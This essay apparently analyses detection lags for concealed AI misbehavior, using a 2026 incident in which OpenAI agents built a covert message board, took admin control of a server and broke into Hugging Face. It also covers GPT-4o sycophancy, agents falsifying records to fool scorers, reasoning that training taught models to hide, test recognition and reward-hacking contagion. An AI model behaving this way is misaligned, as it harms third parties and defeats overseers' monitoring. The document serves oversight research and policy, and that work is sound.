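| Agents break into Hugging Face | Partly concealed | July 11, 2026 | Missing, but public by July 16 | July 20 | July 20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

### A fault that every user could see

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

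Before launch, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

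The detection lag was therefore about three days from the start of the rollout, and the fix took another day or two. But if the testers' unease counts as the first credible accusation, OpenAI was warned before the update was released. Nobody has published the date of that warning, so the full response lag is unknown.

Three days is a poor guide to how long it takes to detect concealed misbehavior, because the flattery was visible in answers that a very large number of people read.

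### Ten weeks of warnings

The other five rows belong to one chain of events. They come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report OpenAI published the same day.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training new models to work as agents. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and most had no permission to contact other agents or use the internet. But they shared an internal server that they could install software from. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on that server asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, which turned the server into a message board.

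Around May 26 a team inside OpenAI noticed one agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents that were using the board during ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the server, which also wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

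OpenAI's agents set up a new board on July 8, and from July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. OpenAI did not learn until July 20 that its own agents were responsible. Another alert had led its investigators to a set of stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already canceled two of them after the break-in.

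The detection lag for the message board depends on which staff could have stopped the agents. It was two weeks if the team that noticed the board in late May could have done so, and about six and a half weeks if only the staff on call in June could. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance in early July. The response lag was almost eight weeks, counting from the late-May sighting. OpenAI had most of the information it needed long before it acted, as in the Wirecard case, though its delay was weeks rather than years.

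OpenAI took nine days to detect the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed within five. The break-in was largely over by July 13, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. It therefore lasted about three days, a third of the time OpenAI took to discover it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

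### What came to light only because someone looked

The incidents with dates are probably the ones that were easiest to notice. The agents on the message board crashed a server and set off several alerts, while an agent that quietly falsified one result would have done neither.

The second row of the table shows how long less obvious misbehavior can go undetected. After the break-in, OpenAI used improved monitoring tools to review records of past training. It found a training run in which agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools to find ways to cheat. Some of this behavior earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. One agent, whose task was to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original, copied it and received a high score.

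That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had the evidence in its records, but only a much larger failure prompted a search for it. The software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests was likewise available to anyone with a reason to examine it.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the problem extends beyond one company, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many other incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks the agents completed honestly.

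Developers have also been searching systematically for only a short time. Anthropic's May 2025 *System Card* for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of whether a model's aims and behavior match what its developer intends. Falling detection lags in later years could be partly due to developers having begun to search systematically.

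### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A developer can have a second model read this text and flag any passage that suggests cheating or unauthorized activity. Human fraudsters do not usually leave a written record of their reasoning.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning works when the reasoning is candid, as much of it was in the Hugging Face incident. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and then carried on. OpenAI ran reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests involved in the incident. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In that case, OpenAI would have known about the attack by July 10 instead of July 20.

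That estimate is probably too favorable. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may perform worse on the next one. Staff may also let the activity continue after an alert. In June the staff on call received an alert, found the cause and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff follow this rule, it would cut the response lag for those alerts from weeks to half an hour.

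Detecting misbehavior also requires reading the records. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. No human team could read that much in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis.

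GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, read the transcripts. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

Some agents did try to conceal their actions from the automated scorer. At least 20 percent of the agents in the data wrote that they were interested in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, never people. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, so the investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

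Training can remove that candor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who watched only the first figure would have concluded that training was making the model more honest. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

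A monitor that relied entirely on the reasoning would thus have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three. How much this delays detection depends on how often the misbehavior recurs. If a model takes three shortcuts and each independently has a 36.4 percent chance of going unmentioned, the chance that it mentions none of them is only about 5 percent. Developers would still catch repeated misbehavior quickly, but they would miss many one-time acts. They could also miss repeated misbehavior for a long time if the model consistently left one kind of shortcut out of its reasoning.

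Researchers had already produced a similar result deliberately. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarizes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read models' reasoning detected reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Vaid also cites later work that found concealment can arise even when training penalizes only a model's final actions.

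Training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide its misbehavior from that monitor, so developers have to choose between using a monitor for training and using it to detect misbehavior.

Reasoning may also become less informative without any such error. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Detection lags from incidents in which agents wrote down their plans may underestimate how long detection will take for models that write down less.

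### When a model recognizes the test

Some models can recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions during regulators' tests, and the developer may learn about the misbehavior only after release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, the developer has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one case in 100 tests. If the model recognizes 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, the chance falls to 18 percent. The developer would then need about 1,500 tests, instead of about 150, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. The developer could need far fewer if the tests were harder to recognize.

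OpenAI studies a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it, as well as about the task. OpenAI considers this harmless in itself but notes that a model can't get around its monitors without it. It also warns that models may stop writing out this reasoning as training continues. A model that makes fewer remarks about being tested could therefore be less aware of tests or just writing less about them.

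OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the lack of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI added that warning on September 9, six days after first publishing the card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

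However, recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were taking ExploitGym, and much of the attack came from their reasoning about how it was scored. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so breaking into another company's systems did not improve the agents' scores.

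Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI had switched off many of its safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, attempts to compromise computer systems became less frequent, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Volkswagen's tests only made its cars look cleaner than they were on the road, but an AI developer can't assume that its own tests mislead in only one direction.

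### What planted faults can measure

Data from real incidents leaves out the faults that developers never found. Blind audits avoid this problem because researchers train a model to have a particular fault, then give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is. The researchers can therefore count the investigators who fail to find the fault as well as those who succeed, and time each search from a known start.

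If six of ten teams examining such a model found the fault within three days, the detection likelihood over three days would be 60 percent for that fault and those investigators. If half the teams could search the training data and the rest could only question the model, the difference between the groups' results would show how much the extra access helped. Fraud researchers can't measure detection likelihood this directly. In the Arthur Andersen study, they had to assume that new auditors exposed every fraud at the firm's former clients.

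A planted fault can still differ from one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant a fault with training aimed at that behavior, which may leave unusually clear traces in the training data or the model. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from several changes that each seemed harmless. Researchers can also plant only faults they have thought of. Most importantly, investigators in a blind audit know that they should be searching, whereas OpenAI's staff looked for cheating in past training runs only after the Hugging Face incident gave them a reason.

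The time a blind audit takes therefore measures only the search, which is one part of the detection lag. If investigators start looking six months after a fault appears and find it in three days, the detection lag is about six months.

Vaid's experiments offer some evidence that planted misbehavior can differ from real misbehavior. He showed AI agents an example of cheating and measured how many copied it. Of 84 agents, 48 cheated when another agent had written the example, but only 11 of 84 did when the experimenters had written it. An experiment that used only examples written by the experimenters would have badly underestimated how easily cheating spreads.

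### Do AI agents report one another?

Many human frauds are discovered because an employee reports them. As companies use teams of AI agents, the agents could in principle report each other's misbehavior in the same way, since they see each other's work and don't risk losing a job.

The Hugging Face incident is discouraging. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that they did so even though they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents also mentioned helping their peers and the general usefulness of the board's research on cheating.

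A few agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left, others objected on the board to particular tactics, and some tried to stop a transfer of private data. But OpenAI does not describe any agent that alerted its staff, and objections that only other agents read don't help the developer detect misbehavior sooner. The agents may have had no obvious way to reach a person, in which case we could infer little about whether they would use a hotline.

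Vaid tested the question more systematically in 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents. Each agent received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so any correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

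When agents of one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw that the automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Agents working alone also cheated much more often, in 30 of 68 cases, when a sentence in their instructions said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests.

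Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Developers would want this behavior, but the experiment did not measure whether the model would also report the teammate, as a whistleblower would.

Catching a cheat also didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, so it caught more than 99 percent of them with almost no lag. But of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record, 59 cheated too, even though the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected. This is like a company telling its whole accounts department how a false invoice was made and that the auditors had caught it.

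Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early ones. When the shared record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after a warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the system had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. The warning's location also seemed to matter. A note in the shared record left cheating almost unchanged, while a chat message in a separate experiment reduced it from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

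Timing also mattered in larger groups. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12 percent after three rounds when they posted warnings. Reporting a dishonest bookkeeper a month late costs the employer another month of losses, but late reporting among AI agents may also increase the number of offenders.

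These figures measure the effect of warnings, not how often agents would give them, because the experimenters arranged the warnings and had a model write them from a fixed prompt. Paglieri and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, observed agents that reported a cheat to their group unprompted, but those agents had no tools to stop the cheat from spreading. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a single faulty test, where cheating is tempting and easy to define.

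### Why teams of agents miss problems

Agents can also fail to report a problem because none of them looks for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

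The instructions set two incompatible goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms.

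Teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

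The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each programmer built one part of the software, and teams were less likely to run the whole thing on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

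The single agent's average advantage across models fell from 24 points to an estimated 4 after accounting for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it. This strongly supports the explanation, but an AI model classified the behavior from transcripts after learning how each run had turned out, and it may have looked harder for lapses in the bad runs. On the recommender task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

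Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any part of it, helped much more. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and that combination was the most reliable across both tasks.

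The lead's authority probably matters as much as the title, as the thwarted internal investigation at Wirecard suggests. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar role in teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests. They put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it explicit authority over the team. With one older model, Claude Opus 4.1, those teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

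However, nobody in these teams was hiding anything. Any agent that ran the software could find the errors, and all the agents had the same goals. A safety lead would have a harder time catching a teammate that falsified its test results, and might even copy it, as most of the agents in Vaid's experiments did.

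## Could outsiders expose what an AI company conceals?

Better monitoring of a model can't expose a problem that the developer's staff already know about and keep to themselves. Somebody has to get the information to a person outside the company who can act on it.

An AI company's staff can know something for weeks before the public does, as happened with the message board that OpenAI's agents built. A team inside OpenAI noticed the board around May 26, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI first disclosed it ten weeks later, on August 5, at a security conference. OpenAI does not seem to have hidden the board deliberately, since its own leaders had not understood what it meant. But outsiders had no way to see it, and OpenAI chose when to tell them.

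### Employees who speak up

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57 percent) suffered retaliation. The evidence for three others is unclear, so the true number could be as high as 20 (67 percent). At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats.

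In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years and an average of about seven. Without two cases that lasted 26 and 38 years, the average would be about four.

The three years run until the wrongdoing stopped, so they don't measure how long it took to detect. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so much of the three years probably passed before they discovered it or after they first reported it.

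Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 25 made their last report to an outsider. Many internal reports evidently failed, as at Wirecard, where insiders went to a newspaper after the company's investigation stalled.

The sample includes only people whose reports had some effect, and most of them are famous. Wrongdoing may last longer when insiders stay silent or nobody listens to them. The focus on famous cases probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story.

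### What the law protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers of the largest AI models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The term means a risk that a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

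An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them.

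These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who happened to find a hidden fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking and so may not help if the fault is dangerous but legal. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can hide many faults without making any statement about them.

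SB 53 also limits its protection to employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does, and possibly a larger share because they may be giving up very well-paid careers. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. Penalties would probably have to be much larger for a share to persuade people to come forward. Money isn't the only motive, though, and at least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have moral ones.

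The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act, starting in August 2026. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

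OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The three researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

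OpenAI has not specified what information it meant, and Korbak said he received no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. This may not be a whistleblowing case, since Korbak and Balesni describe ordinary work with outsiders rather than an attempt to expose a secret. If they had been telling METR about a danger, SB 53's special protections would probably not have applied.

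The researchers also said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now hesitate to talk to evaluators, evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing these three.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, "to monitor model safety". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors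 have no deadline for finishing their work.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, giving the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

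Auditors' ability to expose concealment depends largely on what they are allowed to examine. They could check the records that the developer selects against records it doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's logs or those of a company that the developer's agents attacked. At Wirecard, the banks' direct answer provided that independent check.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. An AI auditor who reported a serious problem could therefore lose the client, as auditors who expose fraud often do. Making audits compulsory doesn't remove that risk if the developer can choose a more lenient firm the next year.

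An outsider who charges nothing can still depend on the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it worked on OpenAI's terms:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, and its earlier training incidents and planned fixes were out of scope.
- It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
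- It allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The arrangement also had strengths. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. OpenAI twice invited them back after a planned two-day visit, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. A company with more to hide might have been less helpful.

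### When the reporting clock starts

California and New York require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's rule is part of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did |
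| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery |
| Can the public obtain the report? | No, but the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027 | No, but the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2028 |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but when it starts may matter more. A Californian developer could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident because managers were still deciding what the evidence meant. In New York, knowing the facts can be enough to start the deadline. That would be useful in a case like the message board, where some staff had seen the evidence but leaders hadn't understood it.

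Neither deadline applies unless the event counts as an incident. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research organization, found it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

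If these rules had covered the break-in, OpenAI's public disclosure would have come well before either deadline. The company confirmed on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and said so publicly the next day. If the rules had also covered the message board, and the reporting period had started on May 26, New York would have received a report by May 29 and California by June 10, both at least a month before the break-in. A broader definition could therefore have made more difference than a shorter deadline.

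A reporting rule also relies on the developer to report itself. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines "large" as more than $500 million. If a third of violations came to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for corporate fraud, the expected penalty for staying silent would be about $330,000 at most. Damage to the company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent.

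Both states also require large developers to send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Cal OES, the California office that receives these summaries, accepts incident reports through the same confidential channel. The summaries could alert officials to a problem with an unreleased model, which the public can't test, but developers write them themselves.

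### What other outsiders can see

| Outsider | What they can examine | What they usually can't see | Reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Released models and whatever the developer shares | Other internal records and models | Research and public safety |
| Companies that AI agents attack | Damage to their own systems | Who runs the agents | Protecting themselves and their customers |
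| Users | Answers from released models | Unreleased models and test results | Avoiding harm or wasted work |
| Journalists | Public documents and what insiders tell them | Most internal records | A good story |
| Investors | Company filings and released models | Most internal records | Profit |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. According to KQED, Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions and recognized that the attacker seemed to be an AI agent. But the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's only when OpenAI said so on July 21. A company that wanted to hide its part in such an attack might have stayed silent for longer, unless the victim or the police traced the attack to the company.

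Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published promises, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the public can't tell whether anyone with the power to enforce the law has taken up the accusation.

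Journalists can notice when something is missing from a company's account, even if they can't supply it. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. OpenAI's report also contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems.

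Insiders can fill such gaps, and the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the three dismissals. But insiders who talk to reporters take a risk that SB 53 does little to reduce.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and submit the most serious ones for deeper investigation. Such a log would help outsiders most if they could see all of it and choose which cases to investigate, because a company making that choice could leave out the most embarrassing ones.

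### Would short sellers investigate Anthropic?

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, so investors can now bet against a company whose main business is developing frontier AI models. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI is still private.

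Exposing a safety problem may lower a company's share price less than exposing false accounts. Investors who learn that profits were false have a direct reason to sell, but a hidden fault in a model may not affect profits. The fault matters to shareholders if it could lead to lost customers, lawsuits, new regulation or a delayed product.

Suppose a short seller bets $50 million against Anthropic. If a report of false accounts cut the share price by 19 percent, slightly more than the report on Gildan Activewear did, the short seller would gain $9.5 million before costs. If a report of a safety fault cut it by 2 percent, the gain would be $1 million, and a borrowing fee of 5 percent a year would use that up in about five months.

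Some hidden product faults move share prices a lot when they are exposed. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days when its emissions cheating became public in September 2015. Investors could foresee large fines, recalls and claims from owners. A concealed AI fault would probably need consequences on that scale to have a similar effect, but a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be trivial for Anthropic.

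Meta, whose shares were already listed, disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI had also broken out of a test environment. Comparing its share price with the rest of the market around that announcement would be a start, but one case could easily mislead. Anthropic's share price is especially hard to interpret so soon after the listing. It fell below $83 within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), more than 14 percent below the first day's close. With swings that large, a 2 percent fall caused by a safety report would be hard to distinguish from ordinary trading.

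Short sellers would also struggle to get evidence. Trading on confidential records from an employee could break insider-trading rules. They could legally test Anthropic's released models, much as the university researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road, but not the models it uses only internally. The offering covered only about 5 percent of the company, which may for now limit how many shares short sellers can borrow.

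The listing may do more to encourage Anthropic's own staff to report faults. A listed company has to tell investors about its main risks, so concealing a known fault could become a matter for the SEC. An employee who reported it might then qualify for one of the agency's whistleblower awards.

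## How soon would concealed AI misbehavior be caught?

There are too few dated AI cases to measure how long hidden faults go unnoticed. A simple formula shows what the figures from human fraud would imply for AI, but its results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Let *p* be the share of hidden faults that someone eventually catches, and *m* the median number of months before detection among those. If the chance of detection stays constant, half of the remaining catchable faults come to light every *m* months, while the other faults never do. The share of all faults still hidden after *t* months is:

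share still hidden = (1 − *p*) + *p* × 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

If 90 percent of faults are catchable (*p* = 0.9) and half of the remaining catchable faults are found every six months (*m* = 6), a quarter of the catchable faults are still hidden after a year. Together with the 10 percent that are not catchable, that leaves 33 percent of all faults hidden (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25). If *p* is one-third and *m* is 24 months, 90 percent are still hidden after a year.

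| Share ever caught (*p*) | Median months to detection (*m*) | Hidden after 1 year | Hidden after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 33% | 10% |
| 90% | 24 | 74% | 26% |
| One-third | 6 | 75% | 67% |
| One-third | 24 | 90% | 73% |

Over one year, catching more faults matters about as much as catching them sooner, but over five years it matters far more. A developer that still caught a third of its faults, but caught them four times as fast, would cut the five-year figure only from 73 to 67 percent.

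In ACFE's survey, the six-month figure comes from employee frauds that surveillance exposed, and the 24-month figure comes from financial statement frauds. The one-third is Dyck and colleagues' estimate for large American companies. The 90 percent is an assumption about what a developer with very good records might achieve, and no human evidence supports it.

These figures describe different groups, so we can't simply combine them. Surveillance may catch nearly all employee theft or very little of it, and we can't tell which from how long the caught cases lasted, as Harrington and Wei showed for cartels. Also, *p* and *m* usually change together, because investigators who get better at finding misconduct catch more of it and catch it sooner.

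If uncaught misconduct eventually stops unnoticed, the slowest setting in the table implies that investigators discover about 1 percent of ongoing cases each month, and the fastest implies about 10 percent. The fastest setting is justified only if the differences between an AI agent and a dishonest executive make discovery about ten times as likely.

### Why an AI agent should be easier to catch

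A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same fault, and any copy can expose it. If each task independently has a chance *e* of exposing the fault, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 1 in 100,000, the chance is only 1 percent in a test of 1,000 tasks, but 63 percent over 100,000 tasks and 95 percent over 300,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version of this formula in which each query has its own probability. They note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't yet produced one, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000,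 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to release a model but too rough for predicting a lag, since a tenfold error could mean a lag of ten weeks instead of one.

Exposure requires an agent to misbehave and someone to notice. A 1 in 100,000 chance of exposure per task could mean that the agent misbehaves in one task in 100 and that its monitor detects one misdeed in 1,000.

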